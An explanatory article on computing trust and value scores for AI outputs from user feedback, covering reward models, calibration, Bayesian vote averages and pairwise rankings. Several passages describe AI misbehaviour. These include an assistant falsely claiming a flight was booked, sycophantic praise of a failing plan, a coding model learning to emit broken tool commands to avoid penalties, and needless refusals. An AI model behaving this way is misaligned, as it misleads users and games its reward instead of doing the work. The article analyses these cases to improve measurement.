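# Trust and value scores for AI outputs: computing them from user feedback and keeping them from being gamed

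## Scores on AI outputs and the feedback behind them

A trust or value score is a number that estimates how good an AI system's answer is. Developers compute many of these scores from users' reactions. For example, a man asks a chat assistant how long he can keep cooked rice, finds the reply clear and taps the thumbs-up below it. The company stores the tap, counts it with many others, and may later use it to train a new version of the assistant. OpenAI may also use the entire conversation around a vote for training, even if the user has opted out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic keeps the conversation around a vote for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it.

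The reply about rice is an output, meaning one response of an AI system to one request, in its context. The tap is user feedback, which means any signal from the people who use a system, as opposed to annotators paid by the developer to rate answers. There is no agreed standard for what a score computed from this feedback means, so it helps to distinguish two kinds. A trust score estimates the probability that an output meets a stated standard, such as being correct and safe. A value score estimates how much the output benefits the user compared with a stated alternative, judged with knowledge of the output's consequences. A thumbs-up is only a proxy for either one, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The man liked the answer, but it may have left out that rice kept warm for hours can make him ill.

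### How a tap can change the assistant

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the predictions are mostly random. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until plausible words become likely. Since "right", "around" and "back" would all fit, some randomness remains, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. A vote therefore applies to the answer that user saw, which may differ from what the next user sees.

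A model that predicts text well needs further training to become a good assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on examples of ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Engineers call this training from human feedback when the ratings are based on people's judgements.

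People cannot rate every response that such training produces, so developers build a reward model, a second model that learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta trained on heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a fairly small language model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart at a given point in a conversation. They call this estimate P(Love).

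An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions and compares what they do, which can show whether a new version pleases real users. Han and colleagues ran one with three versions and about a million prompts for each. At one heart per thousand messages, the unchanged version collected roughly 1,000 hearts. A version with a modest amount of training on P(Love) collected 9.7% more, or about 97 extra hearts, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. Because hearts are so rare, even a million prompts per version is barely enough to tell a real improvement from luck.

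### Kinds of feedback and what they cost

A Microsoft guideline for designers of AI products distinguishes explicit feedback, which users give on purpose to improve the system, from implicit feedback, which the system gathers from their actions. The distinction isn't always clear. Han and colleagues call the heart reaction an implicit signal, although choosing it is a deliberate judgement, more like giving a thumbs up or thumbs down.

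| Signal | What it costs the user | What a developer can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One tap, and possibly the privacy of the conversation | Approval or disapproval of one output, without a reason |
| Emoji reaction | A long press and a choice | Liking, often for the tone |
| Side-by-side choice | Reading two answers to one request | Which answer the user prefers, even if both are bad |
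| Written correction | Spotting the fault and putting it into words | What went wrong, sometimes how to fix it |
| Regenerating the answer | A click and another wait | Probable dissatisfaction, or curiosity |
| Continuing the conversation | Nothing extra | Interest, or a problem that remains unsolved |
| Returning the next day | Nothing extra | Satisfaction with the whole product, but not with any one output |

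Signals that require no extra effort from users are plentiful but hard to interpret. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat a user's writing again within ten minutes as a sign of a good answer. For a coding assistant, a quick reply can just as well be a complaint. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a report on the software company Cursor's coding model, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track "dissatisfied" follow-up messages as a sign of failure. They also track whether the model's edits stay in the user's code, which is a closer measure of whether the work was good.

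Explicit feedback is scarce, seemingly mostly because giving it takes effort and can be uncomfortable. Drawing on research on organisations, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feedback by Design* that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the thought, time and social discomfort involved. They cite an automatic search of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in 38,992, just under 4%. Much of it was as terse as "wrong". The few users who give feedback also don't represent the rest because, as Microsoft notes, users with moderate views tend to stay silent.

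Written corrections take the most effort to give and hold the most information, though researchers disagree about how much of it a model can use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback in its full title as a lens for understanding users "But Noisy as a Learning Signal". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute that it is a noisy learning signal. They sorted users' follow-up messages into rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise. They then asked two models to revise faulty answers, once with the user's complaint and once without it. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, the larger model resolved the complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved it 53% of the time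 with the feedback and 26% without it.

A language model judged those revisions, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human checker's, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The improvement itself is more certain, because when the researchers planted errors in answers themselves, the judge agreed well with the human checks and the feedback still helped. The smaller model gained the most, going from 43% to 78%. But a correction that helps one user may not help others. An automatic filter kept only 48% of the real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, she gets a better answer, but the developer learns little about pasta recipes in general.

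### What the score describes

The same feedback can support a score for one output, a kind of request, a model version or a provider. P(Love) scores a single output, and Han and colleagues averaged it over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts to score a version of the chatbot. Such an average can hide differences between kinds of request, so Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, analysed more than 250,000 coding prompts and split its web-development leaderboard by type of task. A business choosing a supplier may want a score for the provider, the company behind the models. That score pools the most data but is the least specific, because a provider may have earned its good record with versions it no longer offers.

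It is not always clear what a user has rated. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used a router to pick one of several model variants for each request (Fortune, 2025), though many people took it for a single model. A user who gave an answer a thumbs-down might have been rating the variant that wrote it or the router's choice of that variant, and it was impossible to tell which from the vote alone.

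### Five uses and the price of an error

The simplest use of a score is to show it to users. If an assistant displays "90% likely to be correct" next to an answer when the true figure is 60%, some users will rely on an answer they would otherwise have checked. This hardly matters for the year of a film but may matter a great deal for the dose of a medicine. In both cases, users can still check other sources, and displaying the score does not change the model.

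A router chooses a model for the user. Arena's *Introducing Max* presents one, built on more than five million votes, that sends each prompt to whichever model should answer it best. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company trained the GPT-5 router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. A user who gets a weak answer or a needless wait from one misrouted request can try again, but a systematic error repeats the problem across all the traffic. Many users blamed the router for the poor reception of GPT-5, and four months later OpenAI withdrew it for users on the free plan and the cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who said that the slow reasoning models had reduced daily use. The router had also been sending users who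 showed signs of distress to models better suited to them, so withdrawing it affected safety as well as speed. OpenAI replied that the new default model did better on safety tests.

On Arena, known as LMArena until recently, visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the site turns these choices into a public ranking. An error in the ranking can lead thousands of buyers who never saw the votes to choose the worse model. Arena claims that the votes have already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. The site has an interest in that being true, but *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, which makes it believable that companies consult the votes before they launch a model.

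Gating a release means using the score to decide whether a new version goes out. Han and colleagues checked P(Love) against ten past versions of their chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between its average on the fixed prompts and the heart rate in live tests. A developer could therefore stop a version that would lose hearts before any user sees it. Han and colleagues advise against using the score alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone. If a bad version passes, every user gets it until the company notices, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. The company can also wrongly hold back a good version, and users then miss an improvement they never learn about.

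Training on the score can magnify its flaws more than any other use. Nobody had trained the ten versions behind that correlation of 0.95 directly to earn hearts. Showing, routing, ranking and gating all apply the score to outputs that a model produces anyway. Reinforcement learning generates outputs in bulk and moves the model toward whatever rates highly, so a flaw that would have affected a few answers can become a habit. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer came to issue broken commands on tasks that it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those commands as failures. At Meta, the version that Han and colleagues trained hardest on P(Love) gained 28% more hearts but also said goodbye more often, with "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up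 from 0.72%.

Such an error is also harder to remove than a wrong label or ranking, which a developer can fix by correcting the score. Training stores the error in the model's parameters, where it can affect answers to questions that nobody rated. Nie and colleagues concluded that their predictions of user signals were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They instead used the predictions to help choose which responses go into the training examples, and relied mainly on the judgements of trained annotators.

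### The feedback loop

Training creates a feedback loop in which users react to the system's outputs, the developer turns their reactions into a score and uses it to change the system, and the changed system produces new outputs for users to react to. A dynamic score is one that the developer recomputes as this feedback arrives.

After releasing a version of Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues filter the new conversations for privacy and safety, draw a varied sample, and have annotators compare alternative responses. They train new reward models on the comparisons and use these to help train a new chat model. They then test the candidate offline and in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each side. Of the eight versions they released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement, their measure of how many people used the characters and how much. Cursor's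 cycle can take as little as five hours. Its engineers collect billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions, derive rewards from them, update the model, test it, and release it. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

Scores go out of date quickly if they aren't recomputed. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model from September 2024 on comparisons that annotators had made at different times. On stored conversations, it picked the preferred response 72.5% of the time in its own batch of data but 57.2% of the time in the October batch. For responses in live chats with annotators, the figure dropped from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. The paid annotators followed much the same guidelines throughout, so a change of instructions is unlikely to explain the drop. Recent data also helped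 the chat model. Training it on prompts from the latest version's traffic, instead of prompts from older versions, raised the depth of engagement by 10.6%.

The people whose votes shaped a system can also end up grading it. Arena entered its router Max in its own anonymous contests under the codename "theta-hat", and Max took first place overall with a score of 1500. This is good evidence that Max picks answers Arena's voters like, but much weaker evidence that those answers are accurate, because a mistake these voters tend to overlook could have affected both the votes used to build the router and the votes that graded it. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard based on both factual accuracy and preference.

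## What trust and value scores should measure

Arena's newest leaderboard puts factual accuracy and preference side by side, but they belong to different scores. For a request x, an output y and a standard S, the trust score is the probability

$$T_S(x, y) = P(y \text{ meets } S \mid x, y)$$

For a person p and an alternative a, such as a web search or another model's answer, the value score is the expected difference

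$$V_{p,a}(x, y) = E\,[\,b_p(y) - b_p(a) \mid x, y\,]$$

where b is the benefit to p, as p would judge it with knowledge of the consequences. The E stands for an average over the ways things might turn out, weighted by how likely they are. Good advice can end badly through bad luck, so one bad outcome doesn't prove that the expected benefit was low.

### Stating the standard, the alternative and the person

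Someone has to specify the terms in each formula before it can give a number. For example, the answer about cooked rice left out the danger of keeping rice warm for hours. It may deserve a trust score of 0.95 if the standard is only that every sentence is true, but it deserves a score close to zero if the standard also requires the warnings a cook needs.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) apply the same requirement to trust in general. They use the word "contract" for the behaviour a user counts on, and hold that "the contract must be explicit" in any discussion of trust. They imagine a model that is right half the time overall, no better than chance, but more often right on some kinds of case. If it scores credit applicants, a loan officer who knows which applicants it judges well can reasonably trust it for those. The trust score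 depends on the request because an average over all requests would hide this difference.

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) provides the nearest precedent for the formula. It defines a "contractual trustworthiness score" as the probability that a model will succeed on a stated contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. The contract specifies the data, the tasks and a rule for marking each result as a success or a failure. A tester with plenty of samples from the contract can measure the success rate directly. Otherwise, she has to infer it from related evidence, which leaves more uncertainty. The trust score applies the same idea to a single output.

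A value score must compare an output with an alternative because benefit is relative. An assistant's code may save a programmer an hour compared with writing it herself, but take her five minutes longer than a better assistant's version would. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a plain list of bestsellers would have. The gains were uneven, so even with a fixed baseline, the measured benefit depended on whose gains were counted. People outside the conversation can matter too. For example, a product description that hides a scratch may benefit the seller who asked for it and harm the buyer.

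Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that comparing trust with trustworthiness requires an oracle, someone or something that can tell whether the output was correct, and that many real decisions have none. This objection applies to any trust score. In their example, a hiker choosing between two foggy paths follows an AI tool's correct advice about which is shorter. When a storm breaks, he finds no shelter on that path, slips and injures his head. Anyone can check which path is shorter, but there may be no way to check which was the right one to take in that weather, because that depends on goals and dangers nobody has listed. This limits where trust scores make sense. A developer can score the tool on distances, but for "the right path" the developer should either state a narrower standard or publish no trust score.

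### Satisfaction, engagement, confidence and users' trust

Satisfaction is how a user feels about an output, usually right after reading it. A thumbs-up records that feeling before the consequences are known and without checking the output against any standard.

Engagement can differ from value because people sometimes act against their own judgment of what is good for them. Someone may keep chatting at midnight and wish the next day that she had gone to bed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with such internal conflicts and finds that maximising engagement does not maximise their benefit. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) partly agrees, saying the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, but this is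 still a measure of engagement, and a user misled by a pleasant answer may return too. Regret, which *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines as what the user lost by following the advice, is closer to value and is roughly a value score with the sign reversed.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can be a poor trust score because it may not match how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a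 baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual chance of being right.

The errors can be large and go in either direction. When models had to name the author of a text in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time, while Claude models understated their confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the overconfidence to a small set of model components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. A developer can also compare stated confidence with checked answers, correct for the difference, and use the corrected figure as an input to a trust score.

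Jacovi and colleagues treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for measuring both during use, and subtracts the system's estimated trustworthiness from the user's estimated trust. The user trusts the system too much if the difference is above a threshold, too little if it is equally far below zero, and has calibrated trust if it is in between. For instance, a user who is 90% sure of answers that deserve 60% confidence has a gap of 0.3, which counts as overtrust at a threshold of 0.1. The threshold is a design choice, and riskier uses call for a smaller one. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), overtrust exposes people to preventable harm, while undertrust makes them reject safe and reliable systems, which in medicine can also cause harm.

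Users' trust can rise while the answers stay the same. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in answers even when the answers were no more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a study that gave high-school graduates hard science problems with AI answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Between about 41% and 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong, depending on the kind of explanation they saw. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance from 57% to 66%. The researchers conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Most of the rise came from right answers, and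 acceptance of wrong ones grew by three to five percentage points, which could be chance with 25 people in each group.

### Four test cases

In the first case, an assistant tells a traveller that it has booked his flight when it hasn't. The standard is that every claim the assistant makes about its own actions is true, and the output fails it. The alternative is that the traveller books the flight himself, and the output leaves him worse off than that because he stops looking for a seat. He is still pleased with the output, and he may not find out that it is false until he reaches the airport.

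In the second case, a man asks for a schedule for taking twice the maximum dose of a painkiller. The assistant refuses, explains the danger and suggests calling a pharmacist, which annoys him. The refusal meets a standard of safe and accurate medical advice. It probably benefits him a great deal compared with being given the schedule, but it may add almost nothing compared with the leaflet in the packet, which has the same warning. If he had instead asked for a forged sick note, a refusal might make him lose a day off and benefit his employer, so its value would depend on whose benefit the score counted.

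A woman shows an assistant her plan to put her savings into a café whose likely sales can't cover the rent. The assistant praises her vision and energy but doesn't mention the rent. The reply might pass a standard that only forbids false statements, since her energy may be real, but it fails one that requires naming serious faults. Its expected value is negative compared with a frank review. If she would have ignored any criticism, though, the praise did her little extra harm.

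The last case is working code in a style the programmer dislikes. It scores high if the standard is passing the tests and low if the standard includes her team's style rules. It has some value to her unless restyling it takes longer than writing the code from scratch. She may also come to trust the assistant too little. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that people can trust someone with one task and not with another. A single thumbs-down can't show whether she has stopped trusting the assistant's logic or only its style.

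| Notion | False booking | Correct refusal | Praise for a bad plan | Correct code, disliked style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | Near zero | High | Low if the standard requires naming faults | High for passing tests, low if style counts |
| Value score | Negative against booking it himself | Positive against the schedule he wanted | Negative against a frank review | Positive against writing it by hand, unless restyling takes longer |
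| Satisfaction at the time | High | Low | High | Low |
| Engagement | Short visit, probable return | He may leave | Long conversation likely | Deleted edits, more follow-ups |
| Model's stated confidence | Probably high, since it states the booking as fact | High or low | Probably high | High or low |
| User's own trust | Too high | Probably too low | Too high | Possibly too low |

The false booking and the empty praise score higher on satisfaction than the refusal and the working code, but mostly lower on trust and value. These cases are deliberately awkward, and the scores will agree more often on ordinary requests. But a developer who trains a model on satisfaction alone rewards it for misleading users in ways that please them.

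### What existing trust scores measure

Several published trust scores measure users' attitudes. *AI Trust Score* (Wang and Moulden, 2021) describes a Microsoft metric for AI features in workplace software. Business users respond to several statements, including whether a feature makes them more efficient and whether they understand how and when to use it. A product team can use the answers to judge whether people are ready to rely on a feature, but not whether they should, since even the traveller with no ticket might give it top marks. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) is even further from scoring individual outputs, since it surveys people about how much they trust an AI brand to do the right thing.

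Another Microsoft team, Collisson, Hardiman and Miner, confuses trust with trustworthiness. *Why people may not trust your AI, and how to fix it* proposes judging whether an experience is "trustworthy" from users' feelings, thoughts and return visits, all of which are evidence of trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research measures trust with a general questionnaire, although telling whether trust is too high or too low also requires a separate measurement of what the system can do.

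Cirne and Calambur (2024), in *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML*, supply a measurement of the system. They work at Workday, which makes business software, and they define trust as a customer's willingness to interact with a system that can err. Their formula, however, contains no measure of willingness. It takes a list M of properties such as uptime, crashes, correct and incorrect predictions, and privacy practices, multiplies each by a weight from a list S, and adds up the products:

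$$W = M \cdot S^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The score is cut off at −1 and 1, and comes to 0.6356 in a simulated example. It measures trustworthiness, or at least the trustworthiness that a provider can claim. Some entries are 1 if a document exists and 0 if it doesn't, so a provider could make up for some wrong predictions by publishing a report on its training data.

The same paper has something like a value score. A factor K compares a customer's efficiency with and without the service, and a K below 1 means the service has made her less efficient. In one simulated round, the provider delivers 650,000 points of value, the customer perceives twice that because K is 2, and she returns 14% of the perceived value in payment and feedback, keeping 1,118,000. K has a defined alternative, working without the service, but it describes what the customer perceives, and a customer who hasn't discovered the missing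 flight booking would perceive a gain.

A method from the software company Cleanlab comes closest to scoring a single output against a standard. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes the method, which asks a language model several times, with different instructions, whether data extracted from a document is correct. In the paper's example, a model read an invoice dated 12 February but returned the date as 31 February and got the total wrong. The output scored 0.18 out of 1. Goh and Mueller aim to find errors and don't claim that the scores are calibrated, so 0.18 means that a person should check this invoice before higher-scoring ones, not that the output has an 18% chance of being correct.

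### One number or several

A release manager has to approve or reject a version, and a router has to pick one model. Both decisions involve trading one quality against another, so it seems better to make that tradeoff openly in a single score than privately in someone's head. This argument assumes that the dimensions are comparable, that someone can fix the weights, and that users share those weights.

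People trade some safety for convenience, as when they accept a small risk of death to drive to the cinema. But a weighted sum assumes that enough of one quality makes up for any shortage of another, at the same rate throughout. No amount of courtesy makes up for an invented flight booking. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from NIST, the US standards institute, states that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) also questions whether combining a system's actual trustworthiness with users' perception of it gives a clear picture of its overall trustworthiness.

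Small changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose version A scores 0.95 for correctness and 0.60 for warmth, while version B scores 0.85 and 0.90. With weights of 80% and 20%, A wins by 0.88 to 0.86. With 70% and 30%, B wins by 0.865 to 0.845. The data don't determine which weights are right. NIST observes that analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but that the choice depends on the values at stake in the context. A company can pick weights and publish them, as Cirne and Calambur do, which makes the score transparent and lets readers dispute the weights but doesn't make the score correct.

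The assumption that users share the same weights is the weakest of the three. An experienced programmer may want only the code, while a beginner needs an explanation with it. A router can largely avoid this problem by keeping separate weights for each user. A release gate has to use one set of weights because everyone gets the same version, and an average of two groups' weights may suit neither group.

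The alternative is to keep separate scores and set a minimum for some of them. A developer could require that at least 99.9% of a version's claims about its own actions are true, set another minimum for safe medical advice, and rank by value only the versions that meet both. A high score for warmth could then never make up for too many false claims, such as saying a booking was made when it wasn't. The minimum can also vary with the use, since an error about a film does less harm than one about a dose of medicine.

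Thresholds have drawbacks. Someone still has to choose them, and NIST leaves that to human judgement. A version at 99.89% fails and one at 99.91% passes, although the difference may be too small for a test to detect. A strict minimum can also block a version that would have done far more good than harm. One remedy is to use a single number that gives extra weight to the worst component, as Goh and Mueller do with the harmonic mean for part of their score. The four fields of the invoice scored 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98, which gives an ordinary average of 0.54 but a harmonic mean of about 0.10. This suits an invoice, where one wrong field makes the whole record wrong, but is less suitable for a chat answer, since a cold tone doesn't make a correct answer false. For chat, it seems better to set minimums for the few failures that nothing can offset and use a value score for the rest.

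### Who is entitled to judge value

Users have the strongest claim to judge what an output is worth to them. A programmer, for example, knows who will maintain her code, what her time costs and how much an unfamiliar style slows her down. An AI developer that overrules her may also have interests of its own, such as longer conversations or answers that cost less to produce. When she rejects working code for its style, it is sensible to conclude that the code was worth less to her than its test results suggested.

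A user has less authority on questions of fact. The traveller can judge how much the trip matters to him, but whether he is pleased doesn't affect whether he has a ticket. Asking him to judge with hindsight, after he has been to the airport, keeps him as the judge but solves only part of this problem. Benk and Sokol point out that an AI system may change a user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change the standard by which she judges it. They also ask whether the hiker's partner, or the doctor treating him, would judge his decision as the tool's designer would.

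A stated standard therefore has to override the user's judgment on matters of fact and where an output harms other people, as with the forged sick note. The painkiller case is harder because an adult may knowingly take risks with his own health, and a rule that ignores this treats him like a child. But the assistant usually can't tell whether he understands the danger or is in a crisis, and the harm may be permanent. These are good reasons for a fixed minimum in such cases, but not for extending it to every risky choice. A company that writes its own standard may serve itself by labeling needless refusals correct, so outsiders should be able to read the standard and test outputs against it.

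In the café example, the standard of accuracy applies to the sales forecast, while the user judges whether the café is worth her savings. The assistant has to tell her that her likely sales won't cover the rent, even if she dislikes hearing it. If she understands that and still thinks a year of running her own café is worth the money, no standard of accuracy shows that she is wrong.

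## Computing a score and updating it

The simplest score a developer can compute from votes is the approval rate, the share that are positive. Suppose 9 of 10 voters liked one answer about cooked rice and 90 of 100 liked another. Both answers have an approval rate of 0.9, but one more thumbs-down would lower the first to 0.82 and the second only to 0.89. An answer with only three votes, all positive, would have a perfect rate and rank above both.

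### Allowing for small numbers of votes

The usual remedy is to treat the true approval rate r as unknown and start from a prior, which states how plausible each rate is before anyone has voted. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The chance of seeing u upvotes and d downvotes in a given order is $r^u(1-r)^d$. Multiplying this by a flat prior leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, and statisticians call the result the Beta(u + 1, d + 1) distribution. Its mean is

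$$\frac{u+1}{u+d+2}$$

which amounts to adding one imaginary vote each way. The answer with 9 of 10 now scores 0.833, the one with 90 of 100 scores 0.892, and the one with 3 of 3 scores 0.80, so the answer with the most support comes first.

A lower confidence bound reflects how sure the developer can be of a score, which the mean doesn't. It is the rate that the true rate exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. At 95%, it is about 0.84 for 90 positive votes out of 100, 0.64 for 9 out of 10, and 0.47 for 3 out of 3. Ranking by this bound makes sense where a wrongly high score does the most damage, as with a label on medical answers. But an answer with no votes starts at 0.05, so if an app shows only its top answers, a good new one may never get the votes it needs. A router can avoid this by sending a small share of its traffic to untested models.

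Both calculations assume that votes are independent and that the true rate stays the same while votes are collected. Ten thumbs-downs from one angry user provide little more information than one, but the formula counts all ten. It also treats careful and careless voters the same unless the developer weights them by reliability.

### A trust score for a coding agent's notes

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a working score of this kind at the software company SAP. The system turns lessons from programmers' work into short question-and-answer notes, which coding assistants look up during later tasks. By 22 July 2026 it had produced 1,144 notes for a few internal teams. Each note has a trust score from 0 to 10 with five components, and both people and coding assistants can vote on the note.

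| Component | Maximum points | How the system awards them |
|---|---|---|
| Working example | 2 | All or nothing |
| Caveats | 1 | All or nothing |
| Recency | 1 | In full for 30 days, then falling steadily to zero at two years |
| Assistants' votes | 4 | 4 × B |
| People's votes | 2 | 2 × B |

The system computes B separately for assistants and people, as

$$B = \frac{vR + mC}{v + m}$$

where v is the number of votes, R is the share of upvotes, C is the prior mean of 0.5, and m is the weight of the prior. This is a Bayesian average, in which m works as a number of imaginary votes. With m = 2 it would equal the Beta mean above. Dhanyamraju and Raghav use a stronger prior, with m = 10 for assistants and m = 3 for people.

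In their example, a new note gets 4 points for its age, working example and caveats. Before any votes, B is 0.5 for both assistants and people, which adds 2 points and 1 point respectively, for a total of 7.0. After three assistants and one person vote for the note, B rises to 8/13 (0.615) for assistants and 2.5/4 (0.625) for people. Those components are now worth 2.46 and 1.25 points, so four unanimous votes raise the total by only 0.71, to 7.71.

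The prior also determines whose votes matter most. One person's upvote on a new note adds 0.25 points and one assistant's adds 0.18, although assistants' votes can contribute twice as many points in the long run. The assistants' component reaches 90% of its maximum after 40 unanimous upvotes, while the people's component reaches 90% of its own after only 12.

This score isn't a probability, and Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that they haven't calibrated it against success on coding tasks. The fixed points could also lead an assistant that sorts notes by trust score to rank advice that voters had rejected above advice that nobody had judged. If 20 assistants and 10 people all vote against a new note that has an example and caveats, it still scores 4.9, because votes can't change its first 4 points. An old note with no example, caveats or votes scores 3.0. Setting a minimum for B would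 fix this problem.

### Forgetting old votes

SAP's recency component depends on the age of the note, but old votes never lose weight. If a software update makes a note wrong after assistants have given it 200 upvotes, it takes 200 downvotes to bring B back to 0.5.

A dynamic score can instead give old votes less weight. One common rule multiplies the old score by a decay factor λ each time a vote x arrives, with x = 1 for approval and x = 0 for disapproval:

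$$s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\, x$$

Suppose a model's true approval rate has been 0.9 for a long time and suddenly drops to 0.5. After n more votes, the score will on average be $0.5 + 0.4\lambda^n$. With λ = 0.99, it will still be about 0.65 after 100 votes. A smaller λ makes the score adjust faster, but the score then depends on fewer votes and varies more by chance.

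| Decay factor | Votes until half the gap has closed | Typical random error at a true rate of 0.5 | Average score 100 votes after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.035 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.011 | 0.86 |

With a factor of 0.9, the score for an unchanged model would often be 0.4 one day and 0.6 the next. A serious fault could go unnoticed for hundreds of votes if the factor were 0.999. A team can keep a fast score to alert engineers and a slow one for reports, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for earlier warnings.

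Decay per vote also runs at different speeds for different products, since a hundred votes might take a minute on a popular assistant and a year on an internal tool. Decay by calendar time avoids this. Arena (2026) uses it on its leaderboard for agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), so that recent sessions count most as new models enter. But calendar decay also discards evidence about a rarely used system that hasn't changed. As that evidence is discarded, the score should move back toward its prior and its confidence interval should widen. Both happen automatically if the developer shrinks the counts of upvotes and downvotes instead of the average.

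A developer who replaces a model version knows when the change happened, so they don't have to wait for old votes to decay. Say 900 of 1,000 voters approved of the old version, and the new one gets 15 upvotes in its first 30 votes. Pooling all the votes gives a score of 0.89, which almost completely hides the drop. Discarding the old votes and starting from a uniform prior gives 0.50. A compromise uses the old approval rate as the prior mean C with a small weight, such as m = 20, and gives 0.66. If 27 of the 30 had approved, matching the old rate, the compromise would have given 0.90 and the fresh start 0.875.

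The compromise is useful for rarely asked questions, where votes arrive slowly. For a release gate it seems better to discard the old votes, since the new version may have lost the quality that earned them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records such a reset in July 2026, when the site recomputed Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The site also lists some dated snapshots of a model as separate entries, so that votes for one don't count toward another.

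### From pairwise choices to strengths

A side-by-side choice shows only that a user preferred one model's answer to another's, so it doesn't produce an approval rate. A model may also have a high win rate because its opponents were weak. Ranking models that faced different opponents therefore requires an assumption about how results carry over from one pair to another.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that odds multiply. If users prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Choose any model as a reference and let $\theta_i$ be the logarithm of the odds that model i beats it. The log-odds that i beats j are then $\theta_i - \theta_j$, and converting them back into a probability gives

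$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each model therefore has a single number, its strength, which is convenient but can misrepresent users' preferences. Users might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, and if the margins are equal, all three models get the same strength. The method also doesn't account for ties, which analysts often count as half a win for each side.

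Leaderboards usually report strengths on the scale of the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. On that scale

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

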